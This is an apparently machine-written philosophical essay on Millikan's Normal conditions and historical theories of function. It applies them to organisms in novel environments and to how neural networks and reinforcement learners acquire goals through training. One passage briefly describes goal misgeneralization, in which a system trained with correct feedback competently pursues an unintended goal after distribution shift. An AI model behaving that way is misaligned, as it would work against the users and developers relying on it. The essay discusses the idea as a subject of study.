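# Normal conditions, novel situations and the goals of trained AI systems

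## Functions from selection and goals from training

Biologists often explain a part of an organism by what it is for. Hearts are for pumping blood, and a zebra's stripes, on the leading hypothesis, are for keeping biting flies away. Many philosophers read such claims as claims about the past. On their view, the function of a trait is something that earlier instances of the trait did and that helps explain why the trait exists now. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems talk in a similar way. After correcting or rewarding a system's behaviour over a long course of training, they speak of the goal it has picked up.

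Selection histories and training histories are both finite. Animals move into places where their ancestors never lived, and engineers use trained systems on cases that training did not include. Philosophers have a developed literature on this problem for organisms, much of it building on the work of Ruth Millikan. She uses "Normal conditions" for the circumstances that an explanation of a trait's past successes has to mention. The problem is newer for AI systems, and researchers can run experiments on it.

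### How selection gives a trait a function

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Both effects are reliable, and doctors find the noise useful, but only the pumping helps explain why animals still have hearts. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well survived and reproduced, and the noise came with the pumping. According to the selected-effects theory, as the philosopher Justin Garson outlines it, the function of a trait is whatever natural selection, or some comparable process, recently selected it for. Pumping is therefore a function of the heart, and the noise is a side effect.

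A trait's effect can help explain why animals have the trait, even though the effect comes after it, because the effect and the trait it explains belong to different animals. Stripes on past zebras deterred flies (tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, for reasons nobody fully understands yet), striped zebras outbred stripeless ones, and stripes are common today partly for that reason. Garson thinks this helps explain why zebras in general have stripes, but that genes and development explain why one particular zebra has them.

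Larry Wright gave the first developed philosophical defence of a historical definition of function in the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. He proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if Z is a consequence of X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. This definition is too broad. If a man grabs a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, the current runs through him because he is holding on, and he is holding on because the current runs through him. Letting the current through would therefore count as the function of his grip. The definition also seems too narrow, since a thing that has stopped producing Z would apparently lose the function of producing it.

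Karen Neander's 1991 definition avoids both problems by naming natural selection as the process and referring only to past effects. It defines an item's proper function as what items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and caused natural selection to favor the genotype that produces the item.

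A trait can malfunction because its function depends on what earlier traits of its kind did. A diseased pineal gland may be unable to secrete the hormone melatonin, but secreting melatonin is still its function, because earlier pineal glands did so and that explains why animals still have them. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, distinguish a trait's function, which depends entirely on its history, from its ability to perform that function, which depends entirely on its current structure. Biologists also use "function" more loosely, to mean whatever a structure's form enables it to do. In that sense, a crushed kneecap that no longer lets the knee extend does less than before but has not failed at anything. When philosophers call proper functions "normative", they usually mean only that a thing with a function can fail to perform it.

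A trait can be rare and still have a function. Only about one in a hundred male ruffs, a wading bird, mimics females, and the unusual features of these males have functions even though nearly all other males lack them. A trait can also lose a function that selection favoured long ago. Penguins' flippers and emus' small wings descend from forelimbs that selection once favoured for flight, but flight is no longer their function. Some versions of the theory therefore count only recent selection, and anyone applying the theory must decide which period of history is relevant.

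If Garson and Papineau are right, the history that gives something its function need not span generations, because learning within one lifetime could play the same role as natural selection. In their deliberately simple example, a rat is in an unfamiliar place that contains edible red things and inedible blue things. One neuron in its brain tends to fire at red things and another at blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that triggers feeding. The rat gets food when it tries a red thing but not when it tries a blue one, so its brain keeps the connection from the "red" neuron and eliminates the other. On their view, the surviving connection now has the function of causing feeding, because causing feeding explains why it survived. This holds even if none of the rat's ancestors ever met such objects.

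### How engineers train a network

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine which numbers it outputs for a given input. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) starts with the task of telling dogs from cats. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels becomes 30,000 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, and the output should be 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. People supply pictures labelled with the right answers, rather than rules about ears or whiskers, and a cost function (or loss) that measures how far the outputs are from those answers. An algorithm then searches for weights that make the cost small.

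The search goes in small steps. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes them for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that helped to define the field. The training procedure takes an image from the training set and feeds it in. The network outputs a probability for each of 1,000 categories. The algorithm compares these with the correct label and changes the weights slightly so as to make the right answer more probable, then moves on to the next image. In symbols, each step is

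s → s − η∇L

where s is the whole list of weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign makes the weights move downhill.

Language models go through much the same process with text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* with its last word, "way", removed. Training adjusts the model to make "way" a more probable continuation. In a later phase, fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and further adjustments make highly rated responses more likely.

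In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent receives a description of its current situation (the state) and produces an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and a new state that depends partly on that action. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct. Butlin's example is DQN, a system that reached human-level performance on Atari video games. Its input was the pixels on the screen and its reward was the score.

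The difficulty is that a move which scores nothing now may be the only way to a high score later, so the algorithm has to pass credit backwards. DQN does this by estimating a quantity Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s (here s stands for a state of the game, not for the weights). After each move the algorithm shifts its estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

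Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that opening a door in a game earns no reward, but the room behind it holds treasure, and that all the estimates start at zero. The first time the agent takes the treasure, the estimate for taking it goes up. The next time the agent opens the door, R is still zero but Q(s′, a′) is now positive, so the estimate for opening the door goes up too, and after enough play the agent opens the door because of the treasure behind it.

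Butlin distinguishes a system having a goal from its parts having functions. The weights that make AlexNet output "panda" for pictures of pandas persist because they have that effect, so they have a function, much as a heart does. But AlexNet's outputs don't affect what it sees next, and its training is not sensitive to sequences. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, comes to produce outputs because of what they contribute to reward over a whole episode, and Butlin thinks this is enough for the system as a whole to have a goal. He thinks the same is true of systems whose weights engineers have frozen after training, since their outputs still come from the same kind of history.

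On this view, if engineers used labelled examples to train a second network to copy everything a reinforcement learner does, the copy would behave identically but have no goals. Butlin accepts this, though some readers will find it hard to accept. Anyone who thinks that whether a heart is defective depends on what hearts did in the past has at least some reason to agree with him, but they could also hold that functions depend on history and goals do not.

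### Training distribution and deployment

The training distribution is the range of situations on which engineers train a system and how often each occurs. Deployment is the use of the system after training. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of situations in deployment. Some shifts change only the frequency of situations. For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs may be used at a kennel, where most of the animals are dogs. Other shifts introduce kinds of situations that were absent from training.

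Engineers check how a network handles new inputs by holding back part of the data as a test set. They do this because, as Hanada explains, a network could memorise the training pictures, answer perfectly on those, and be useless on others. But a test set taken from the same collection contains new pictures of the same kind. If every dog in the collection stands on grass and every cat sits on a sofa, a network that responds to the animal and a network that responds to the background would both score perfectly in training and on the test set. Telling them apart would require a picture that breaks this pattern, such as one of a cat on grass.

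*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a model's weights can both score well on the training data and still produce different outputs on other inputs. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random initial weights, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Goal misgeneralization is one way this can go wrong, in which a system that received correct feedback in training competently pursues an unintended goal in a new setting.

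### The analogy between selection and training

Natural selection and training both keep features that had certain effects. Butlin compares the two in detail. In natural selection, traits affect how organisms fare in their environment, which determines how many offspring they have and so how common the traits become in the population. In learning, a system's features determine its outputs, the outputs bring feedback, and the feedback determines which features persist and which change. Butlin rightly adds that the analogy is not perfect.

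Selection ordinarily works on a population of organisms that reproduce, while training modifies a single network. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that neither populations nor reproduction are essential to the process that builds adaptations. He uses the example of a single combination lock, which has no offspring and whose 23 lettered wheels must show a particular phrase. Spinning all the wheels every second until the phrase appears would take an expected 10²⁵ years or so, but if each wheel is left alone once it shows the right letter and only the others are spun, the expected time falls to about ten minutes. Arthur counts neural network training as the same sort of process because each step is small, so every state of the weights resembles the one before, and the changes become smaller as the loss nears its minimum, so good settings last longer than bad ones.

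Another difference is that mutations are random, whereas the training algorithm calculates which way to move the weights. Arthur compares this to selective breeding, where people also steer the variation. Goldstein and Levinstein think the difference is irrelevant to functions, since in both cases an optimisation process sets a standard against which performance can be normal or abnormal. That seems right on the selected-effects theory, which bases a trait's function on why the trait persisted, regardless of how the variants arose. However, individual weights keep changing until the last step of training, so it is more accurate to say that a disposition persists, such as the disposition to output "panda" for pandas.

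Philosophers dispute whether training is selection in the strict sense. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, defends Millikan's requirement that only reproductions, or things derived from them, have functions, while Garson and Papineau think it is enough for one thing to outlast its rivals because of what it does. The analogy can still serve as a working assumption, because the results of both processes depend on particular past events. Stripes are common because of encounters between particular zebras and particular flies, and DQN plays as it does because of the screens it was trained on and the points it scored on them. If a function or a goal comes from such a history, what does it imply for a situation the history never included?

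## What Normal conditions are

Past hearts pumped blood in particular circumstances, such as inside bodies that had air to breathe. If the function of a heart today depends on what those hearts did, then applying that history to a new situation requires knowing which of the old circumstances matter. Air matters and the phase of the moon doesn't, but many cases are less clear. Ruth Millikan's notion of Normal conditions is meant to identify the circumstances that matter. It builds on her definition of proper function, which she published in 1984 in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*.

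### Two ways to have a proper function

The full definition takes up two chapters of that book, but Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough version. An item has F as a proper function, more or less, if it meets one of these conditions:

1. The item is a reproduction of earlier items, such as a copy or a copy of a copy. Those earlier items actually did F, partly because of the properties that the reproduction preserves, and the item exists now because they did.
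2. The item is the product of some earlier device. In its circumstances, that device had doing F as a proper function, and in such circumstances it normally gets F done by producing an item like this one.

Hearts and instinctive behaviours meet condition 1. F can be a heart's function only if the heart's ancestors actually did F, so an ability they never used doesn't count. A lucky success that had nothing to do with the copied properties doesn't count either.

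Condition 2 covers things that may have no ancestors of their own kind. Millikan (2021), in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, gives the example of a copying machine, whose function is to match whatever pattern someone feeds into it. If someone feeds in a drawing made this morning, the machine acquires the function of producing that pattern, a function that perhaps no copier has had before. The sheet that comes out has a derived proper function, meaning one it gets from the machine's function. If low toner makes the sheet too faint to read, its function is still to be readable.

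Both conditions concern the past. Suppose that scattered molecules came together by accident a moment ago and formed an exact double of you. On Millikan's definition, the double's heart has no proper function, because it is not a reproduction of anything. Many people dislike this consequence, but Millikan accepts it and compares the double to fool's gold, which has the marks of gold without being gold. She wants a theoretical definition, like the definition of water as H₂O, so she gives little weight to imaginary cases. She argues that in the real world nothing nearly so complex and well organised has ever turned up without the right sort of history.

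The definition depends heavily on what "normally" means in condition 2. If it meant "usually", functions would depend on statistics. If it meant "when the device works properly", the definition would be circular, because it is supposed to explain what working properly is.

### From past successes to Normal conditions

A honeybee that has found nectar flies back to the hive and dances. The form of the dance varies with where the nectar is, and other workers follow the dance and then fly out. One function of the dance is to get them to the nectar.

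When a worker bee succeeds, there is some explanation of how. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, calls such an explanation normal if it fits the pattern that explained most of the ancestors' successes. Here and below, a capital N in "Normal" marks this historical sense. A Normal explanation describes how the function was performed. Why bees dance at all has a different explanation, though both refer to the same past successes. Neither explanation includes the failures, because dances that sent workers to empty fields did nothing to keep dancing in existence, however many there were.

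It also has to be a single explanation that covers most of the successes. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan (2021) says that the explanation for bees always begins with the fact that there is nectar at the place that a fixed rule assigns to the dance. The workers fly there and find it. She also lists ways in which workers could find nectar without this. Nectar might lie partway along the route, or just west of the indicated spot on a day when a strong east wind blows the bees off course. Or there might be a bee trap at the spot, whose owner is waiting to carry the bees to good flowers. All of these would be accidents, even if a few ancestors of today's bees had once found nectar in the same way.

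*Malfunction Defended* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2017) reports Millikan's 1984 definition of a Normal condition as a condition that one must mention in describing how an item properly performs its function. For the bee dance, Millikan's conditions include nectar at the indicated place, moderate weather, clean enough air, a sun that is not in eclipse, and no traps or bee-eaters between the hive and the nectar. Some Normal conditions are inside the organism, since many parts of the worker bees' bodies must also be in order.

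Normal conditions are always relative to a particular function. The dance gets workers to nectar and so helps to feed the colony. If a plant's nectar were poisonous, workers could still reach it in an entirely Normal way, but the explanation of how nectar fed past colonies depends on the nectar having been fit to eat. The flight would then meet the Normal conditions for getting workers to nectar but not for feeding the colony.

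### What Normal conditions are not

Normal conditions need not be common. Millikan's standard example is sperm, very few of which ever reach an egg, because there are so few eggs to reach. The sperm's tail is still for reaching an egg, because only the sperm that reached eggs passed on the genes for making tails. Sullivan-Bissett points out that "Sperm Normally fertilize ova" is true, while the same sentence with a small n is false.

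A trait can have a function that it almost never performs. Human babies are rumoured to go into instant hibernation when submerged in very cold water. Millikan points out that this must have saved hardly any babies, but it is a function if it saved enough of them to fix the relevant genes in the population. It is not a function if it never saved any and is only a by-product of something else. Conversely, what happens to most members of a species may have nothing to do with their functions. Most little fish get eaten by bigger fish, but this is not biologically normal for little fish, because being eaten is no part of how they have survived and reproduced.

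Averages also depend on irrelevant facts. Average conditions in the universe are nearly empty space at nearly absolute zero. Restricting the average to the conditions that mice are in doesn't solve this. Millikan imagines that someone tosses every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space. Average conditions for a mouse would then be a vacuum, and Amos's main disposition under "normal conditions" would be to explode. Nothing about Amos would have changed, so this can't be the right standard for him.

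Normal conditions come from what happened when earlier cases succeeded, so they can differ from the conditions in which a mouse would do best. Amos would do best in a world without cats, with a drug in his water that stopped his cells from ageing and, if he were diabetic, someone on hand to give him insulin. Past mice had none of this, and his talent for escaping cats has a function only because there were cats and some mice got away. Millikan says elsewhere that the capital N is a reminder that her norms are "ideals rather than averages". This fits with the account above because her ideal is a standard, drawn from those earlier successes, that actual cases can fall short of. It does not include improvements that nobody's ancestors had.

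Normal conditions include only the parts of a trait's ancestral environment that help explain how the trait worked. Ancestral bees lived without roads or radio masts, and their nights were darker. Unless one of these facts made a difference to how dances led workers to nectar, the explanation is complete without it. Confusing Normal conditions with the whole ancestral environment is the mistake that matters most for new situations. If the two were the same, any change from that environment would be a departure from Normal conditions, and we could learn very little about modern life from history.

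Millikan's list includes the absence of bee traps but not the absence of roads, though bees met neither for most of their history. It is better to say that past workers flew from the hive to the nectar without anything stopping them. A trap on the route breaks that condition, but a road under the route does not. The Normal conditions then don't have to contain an endless list of obstacles that nobody had yet invented.

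### New situations and Normal ones

Whether a situation is novel is therefore a separate question from whether it meets the Normal conditions. A situation is novel if nothing of its kind occurred during the history of selection. It is Normal for a given function if it includes every condition needed to explain the function's past successes. All four combinations are possible, as the bee example shows.

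| | **Normal conditions hold** | **A Normal condition is missing** |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar kind of situation** | There is nectar in a wildflower meadow, where the dance indicates. The day is mild and the route is clear. | There is nectar in the same meadow, but a bird that eats bees is hunting on the route. |
| **New kind of situation** | There is nectar where the dance indicates, in a rooftop garden planted with a variety that a breeder produced last year. The route is clear. | There is nectar in the rooftop garden, but a newly invented trap stands on the route. |

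No bee had visited that variety of plant before, and few had ever foraged on a roof. Even so, the workers succeeded for the same reason their ancestors did: there was nectar where the dance indicated, and they flew there. The bird in the meadow is a familiar situation, since birds have eaten bees for a very long time and many earlier workers died this way. But it breaks a Normal condition, because no worker eaten by a bird ever got its nectar back to the hive.

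To tell whether an old explanation still applies to a new situation, one has to check whether the conditions mentioned in the explanation hold, since knowing only that the situation is new doesn't settle the question.

The columns of the table also don't correspond to success and failure. When the bees fly into a trap and its owner carries them to good flowers, they find nectar, but not in a Normal way. An observer who recorded only that they came home full would wrongly conclude that conditions had been Normal.

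Every situation is new in some respect. Each flight, for example, has its own date and perhaps its own exact angle to the sun. Whether a situation counts as novel therefore depends on how finely one sorts situations into kinds. The choice between the columns depends instead on what the explanation has to mention. That would be a clear advantage if there were only one right way to state the explanation, but it is not obvious that there is.

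### How much detail belongs in the explanation

If one identical twin plays the violin and the other the clarinet, the violinist has calluses on the fingertips of the left hand and the clarinettist has one on the side of the right thumb. Millikan observes that we can describe these calluses in two ways. If we describe them by location, they have different functions, protecting a thumb or protecting fingertips, and each function has its own Normal explanation. If we describe them relationally, they all have the same function, which is to protect whatever is directly underneath. The explanation is then the same for each callus, that something kept rubbing where it was and the tissue below was not harmed.

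Only the relational description also covers the ancestors' calluses. An explanation that mentioned violin strings would not apply to calluses that formed before violins existed, so it could not explain why people grow calluses. Millikan takes the same approach to responses to new surroundings in general. If such a response is adaptive by design rather than by luck, there is some relational description under which it is the same response the ancestors gave.

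She also has a test for removing surplus detail. A detail doesn't belong in an explanation if dropping it leaves the explanation just as closely connected to what it explains. For example, a red, fur-lined coat keeps its wearer warm only because it is fur-lined, so its color is surplus. The test also removes the species of flower from the explanation for the bees, and it removes the roof.

Explanations can also leave out too much. "The workers left the hive and came across some nectar" covers every past success, but it also covers the lucky winds and the man with the trap, so it can't separate Normal successes from accidents. Millikan therefore requires the explanation to show how the dancers and the followers worked together, with the dancers systematically varying the dance with the position of the nectar and the followers systematically using that variation.

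How much detail a Normal explanation should include is still partly open. Suppose an experimenter keeps a hive in a large dark hall, with a lamp in place of the sun. A Normal condition is missing if the explanation has to mention the sun, but perhaps not if it only has to mention a bright light that dancers and followers both steer by. If the bees' navigation allows for the sun's movement across the sky, however, a lamp that stays still will mislead them, and the explanation has to include that movement. The right level of detail therefore depends on how the mechanism works, and an investigator may have to take the mechanism apart to find out. Millikan says that she has no particular theory of explanation in mind. She also admits to assuming that some descriptions really are simpler than others, and not just more familiar to us. Readers who reject that assumption will find the test much less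 useful.

Explanations also differ in how far back they trace causes. The workers found nectar because it was where the dance indicated. It was there because clover was in flower, the clover was in flower because it had rained in spring, and so on. If the Normal explanation included all these causes, nearly everything in the ancestral environment would be a Normal condition after all. Millikan's "most proximate normal explanation" is the one that stays closest to the performance itself. It includes the fact that there was nectar at the indicated place, but not how the nectar got there. If a farmer irrigates a field in a drought, only the remote causes of the nectar change, so on this account the workers' situation is still Normal.

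An explanation can be proximate, or close to the performance, and still mention things outside the animal. Male hoverflies, for instance, dart after small moving specks, only some of which are females. In Millikan's view, the most proximate Normal explanation of what their turning mechanism is for mentions catching females, not chasing specks in general, because only catching females led to descendants.

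### How much of the past counts

A Normal explanation covers past successes, but a long-lived trait may have succeeded in different ways. Feathers may have spread first because they kept animals warm, and become useful for flight only later. Explaining how they kept a body warm involves cold air and trapped heat, while explaining how they kept a bird aloft involves the shape of the wing and the density of the air. The Normal conditions for feathers therefore depend on which successes count.

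Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, notes that Millikan's definition, like Karen Neander's, places no limit on how long ago the selection happened. Peter Godfrey-Smith added a limit in 1994, in what he called the modern history theory. Under his definition, pumping is the function of hearts because of how they are copied and selected. Hearts form a family whose members are parts of real biological systems, namely animals, and copy certain properties from one another, such as chambers and valves. They exist now partly because past hearts succeeded under selection *in the recent past* by contributing to the fitness of animals, and selection favoured those hearts because they pumped blood by means of their chambers and valves.

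Godfrey-Smith's requirement about larger systems keeps effects from counting as functions if they help a gene survive but do nothing for the organism's fitness. For example, genes called segregation distorters survive by subverting the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The philosopher Buller explains that a simpler definition would make this effect their function, because it accounts for their survival, but biologists don't describe it that way.

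He looks only at recent selection partly because biologists often know little about early selection. Even if they knew more, a theory that counted early selection might assign the wrong function. Bones, for example, may have started as a store of phosphates, and the organs some eels use to stun prey may once have only sensed it. A theory with no time limit would also have to say that a penguin's flippers are still for flying, though they have lost that function.

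Griffiths, in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, defines "recent" without naming a number of years. By Schwartz's account, the period must be long enough, given the mutation rate and population size, that a trait contributing nothing would have had time to degenerate, as the eyes of cave animals do. This period will be short for some species and very long for others.

Schwartz objects to both theories because useful traits may persist without any recent selection for what makes them useful. Selection requires variants, and there may have been none. He cites an experiment by Stearns and Kawecki, who introduced random genetic changes into fruit flies and found that the traits that mattered most to fitness varied least. Even where there are variants, they may die out for reasons unrelated to what makes the trait useful. Feathers that are bad for flying might also be bad at keeping birds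 warm, so that chicks hatched with them die in the nest before they ever try to fly. Selection would then have preserved good flight feathers without favouring them for flight. Something similar happened when researchers removed the *Syk* gene from mice to study its role in the immune system. Most of the mice died before birth or soon after, apparently because the gene is also needed for blood vessels to develop.

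Godfrey-Smith accepted that if traits mostly persist through inertia, many claims about their functions will turn out to be false. Griffiths also counts selection that would have happened if the mutation rate had not been lower than expected. Schwartz's "Continuing Usefulness" account instead says that for a trait to have the function F, selection must have favoured it for doing F at some time, however long ago, and it must recently have helped its bearers to survive and reproduce by doing F. This looks like the better basis for Normal conditions, because a wing that carried a bird away from a hawk last year succeeded, and the explanation of how it did so is the same whether or not there were birds with worse wings nearby.

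The choice between these accounts can change what we say about the peppered moth. Before 1850, lichen covered the tree trunks near Manchester, and about 99 per cent of the moths had pale wings, which hid them from birds. Then soot killed the lichen and blackened the trunks, and by the end of the century about 99 per cent of the moths were dark. If selection at any time in the past is enough to give a trait its function, the wings of the few remaining pale moths still had the function of hiding them, but the Normal condition for performing it, bark of a matching shade, was missing. On Schwartz's account, the wings lose that function once pale wings have gone long enough without hiding anything. On Griffiths's, it depends on whether the relevant period reaches back to before the soot. So when a bird caught a pale moth on a black trunk, the accounts can disagree about whether its wings failed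 to perform their function or no longer had that function.

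## Failing in a new environment without malfunctioning

Some aquatic insects lay their eggs on roads and buildings, where the eggs die. The insects are attracted to polarized light, in which the waves vibrate mostly in one direction, and these surfaces can reflect it more strongly than a stream does. Roads did not exist for nearly all of the insects' history. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection and subsequent growth*, a paper on egg-laying in midges, calls this egg-laying on artificial surfaces perhaps the most compelling example of animals choosing a habitat where they do worse than they would elsewhere.

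Someone might therefore say that their history is silent about roads. That could mean at least four things:

- No standard applies on a road. Egg-laying has a function at the stream, but on a road there is nothing it is supposed to achieve.
- A standard applies and the insect misses it, but nothing in the insect is malfunctioning.
- Several standards fit the history and now disagree. If the function is to put eggs in water, the insect has failed. If it is to put them where polarized light is strongest, the insect has succeeded.
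- The history does not tell us what the insect will do when it meets a road.

A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the rest. The two about standards and malfunction come first, followed by those about rival functions and the prediction of behaviour, including that of AI systems.

### Why a function does not lapse

*Normal-proper functions in the philosophy of mind* (Rubner, 2022) explains that, on a historical theory, a thing can have a function that it is unable to perform. Its function does not depend on where it is. A diver's lungs have the function of taking up oxygen, even underwater, because past lungs did that. If the diver breathes in water, a Normal condition is missing, and the lungs fail to perform a function that they still have.

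A trait keeps its function even when a Normal condition is missing. Otherwise, a diver's lungs would lose their function when the diver inhaled water and regain it at the surface, and almost no sperm would have the function of reaching an egg. It would also be hard to explain why water is a bad place for lungs, since it is bad only because lungs are for taking up oxygen and can't do that there. Anyone who says that a trait is in the wrong environment is relying on its function, so they can't also say that the environment has taken the function away.

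A trait also keeps its function when it does something new. Griffiths and Matthewson (2018), in *Evolution, Dysfunction, and Disease*, point out that nobody before Usain Bolt had run as fast, but his muscles' activities still have proper functions when he runs the 100 metres.

Some things have no historical standard because they have no function in any environment. Griffiths and Matthewson accept that their theory can't determine whether a mutation in genuinely "junk" DNA is a dysfunction. Reading is a harder case. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma objects that it is probably too recent for selection to have favoured it, so on a historical theory an inability to learn to read could not be a dysfunction. Griffiths and Matthewson reply that someone who has had every chance to learn and still can't very likely has trouble with an ability that selection did favour, such as recognising shapes or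 handling symbols, since otherwise their failure to learn in the normal way would be unexplained. This is plausible for reading, but new skills may not all depend so directly on old abilities.

### Functions limited to appropriate situations

Parts of the body are not supposed to work at full rate all the time. Digestion slows during a sprint, and that shouldn't count as a failure. Examples like this suggest that a description of a part's function should include the situation in which the part is supposed to act.

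The problem came up in a debate about Christopher Boorse's biostatistical theory, which dates from 1977 and leaves history out. On this theory, the normal function of a part is its statistically typical contribution to survival and reproduction among organisms of the same species, sex and age group. Boorse could deal with the sprinter by comparing her gut only with the guts of other people who are sprinting. But the same method would make a fractured leg normal for someone whom a car has just hit, because bones typically break when something hits them hard enough. Kingma raised this dilemma in 2010. As the philosopher Amanda Thorell describes it, a statistical theory can't allow both for functions that vary with the situation and for pathologies that are typical of a situation.

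Garson and Piccinini (2014), in *Functions Must Be Performed at Appropriate Rates in Appropriate Situations*, revised Boorse's theory to escape the dilemma. (Garson outlines the selected-effects theory elsewhere, but both of them think that biology uses more than one notion of function.) Griffiths and Matthewson set out the definitions in full. Take a trait X, such as the gut, and an activity Y, such as digesting:

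1. Y is a function of X if X has a non-negligible chance of contributing to survival or inclusive fitness and, when it does contribute, a non-negligible chance of doing so by way of Y.
2. The appropriate situations for Y are the smallest set S for which P(S | Y helps) ≈ 1, where "helps" means that Y adds to survival or inclusive fitness on that occasion.
3. In a situation inside S, the appropriate rate of Y is one that contributes adequately, compared with the other rates that are physiologically possible. Outside S, the appropriate rate is zero or close to it.
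4. X is dysfunctional if there is at least one situation in S where it cannot do Y at the appropriate rate.

S contains only the situations in which digesting helped. The sprinter's gut is fine because it can digest after lunch. The broken leg is dysfunctional even while its owner is lying still, because it can't bear weight in situations where doing so would help.

This theory comes closer than the historical one to the claim that no standard applies in the wrong environment. For human lungs, taking up oxygen underwater is outside S, so lungs that can take it up in air are not dysfunctional when they fill with water. But the definitions do set a standard outside S, which is to do nothing. This has the strange result that the drowning man's lungs, which take up no oxygen, are working at exactly the appropriate rate. A defender could answer that it is enough to blame the water, without adding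 that the lungs failed. Still, the man is drowning because his lungs are not doing what they are for, and the historical description includes that fact.

The insect on the road is in the opposite position. Laying eggs there never contributes to fitness, so the appropriate rate is zero, and the insect misses that standard by laying them anyway. It is not dysfunctional, though, because it can still lay eggs properly at a stream. Supporters of Garson and Piccinini and supporters of Millikan would agree on this point, for different reasons.

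They could disagree about new situations in which a trait works well. Bees that find nectar in a rooftop garden succeed in the same way as their ancestors. But S only has to cover nearly all of the helpful occasions, and it has to be as small as possible, so it may leave out a rare kind of situation. If it leaves out rooftops, the appropriate rate of foraging on a rooftop is zero, even though the bees come home full. Garson and Piccinini could avoid this by describing the situation more broadly, as one with nectar where the dance indicates, but they would need a reason to prefer that description. Griffiths and Matthewson similarly complain that the choice of comparison group and the phrase "physiologically possible" are loose enough for people to adjust them until the definition gives the answer they already wanted.

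The theories can also differ in what they imply when a whole population changes. Rubner notes that leaving history out has an advantage, because hearts would then have the function of pumping blood even if the world had begun five minutes ago. But if every heart suddenly became unable to pump, it is unclear whether a theory like Garson and Piccinini's would count them all as malfunctioning or as no longer having that function. On the historical theory, they would all be malfunctioning, because what past hearts did would not have changed.

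A historical theorist can still account for the sprinter. Past guts helped their owners partly by slowing down when the muscles needed the blood, so slowing down in a sprint is part of what guts are for. Past lungs did not help anyone by stopping when they flooded, so this explanation does not extend to the drowning man, who still needs to breathe but cannot.

### Dysfunction and mismatch

Philosophers of medicine need to separate a malfunctioning organ from one in an unsuitable environment to decide which failures are diseases. Matthewson and Griffiths (2017), in *Biological Criteria of Disease*, distinguish four ways things can go wrong for an organism. Veit (2021) reports their examples in *Biological normativity*.

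In a mechanism failure, a part can't do what selection favoured it for. For example, one strain of laboratory mouse becomes obese because its receptors for leptin, a hormone that controls hunger, are faulty. An organism can also fail without a faulty part when it is in what Matthewson and Griffiths, borrowing the idea from Millikan, call an "abNormal environment". Male glow-worms in brightly lit towns fail to find mates because their way of searching is "operating in accordance with its design but outside the operating parameters".

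The other two kinds of failure concern fitness and can happen under Normal conditions. A monkey flower on poor ground flowers early, which is the right response to conditions its ancestors also met, but it still produces fewer seeds than its relatives on better ground. In the last case, an organism prepares for likely conditions that don't occur. Some water fleas that have met many predators produce offspring with defences such as spikes. If predators then become scarce, the defences reduce the offspring's fitness without any benefit.

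The monkey flower and the water flea show that doing badly is not evidence of abNormal conditions. In the glow-worm's case, though, Matthewson and Griffiths reject the claim that no standard applies. They count a trait's failure to produce its selected effect as a failure by a biological standard, whether the cause is a broken mechanism or the wrong surroundings. They accept that a trait can fail by that standard without malfunctioning.

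Peter Schwartz thinks they have stretched the notion of disease too far. He holds that something can go wrong *for* an organism when nothing is wrong *with* it, and that something is wrong with it only if a mechanism has failed. He suspects that the other three are loose or metaphorical ways of speaking. Veit answers that biologists use this language successfully in their research, which is a good reason to treat it as scientific. The disagreement matters less here, because neither side has to say that the glow-worm's mate-finding mechanism is defective. They disagree about whether to describe the animal's bad luck in terms of health.

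Some people use "malfunction" more broadly. Rubner considers someone looking through a stereoscope, a device that makes flat pictures look solid. The viewer's visual system signals depth where there is none, and Rubner says we may call the internal state that represents depth malfunctioning, since it can't do its job under those conditions. But the viewer could then cure the malfunction by putting the stereoscope down, with no repair to the visual system, so it is clearer to say that the system has failed and to keep "malfunction" for defects. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* supports a similar separation, arguing that when organisms take bait, get lost or confuse food with poison, their mistakes are not just a kind of malfunction.

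One can often tell a mismatch from a malfunction by moving the organism. A healthy male glow-worm should find mates again in a dark meadow, while the mouse with faulty receptors has them wherever it goes. The test has limits because a mismatch can cause a malfunction. Carbon monoxide poisoning is Matthewson and Griffiths's human example of an abNormal environment, since every mechanism in the body may be working as selection shaped it. But if the poisoning starves the brain of oxygen for long enough, it damages the tissue, and fresh air won't undo that.

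Development raises a different difficulty, because a body can adapt to one environment and then have to live in another. Many of the children conceived during the Dutch famine of 1944–45 later developed obesity, diabetes or heart disease. One hypothesis is that a fetus that gets too little food develops a metabolism suited to scarcity. These children, however, grew up with plenty of food. Garson, in *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*, calls such cases developmental mismatches and argues that some mental disorders may arise in the same way, without any inner dysfunction. Moving an adult back into a famine would not be a fair test of whether anything is malfunctioning.

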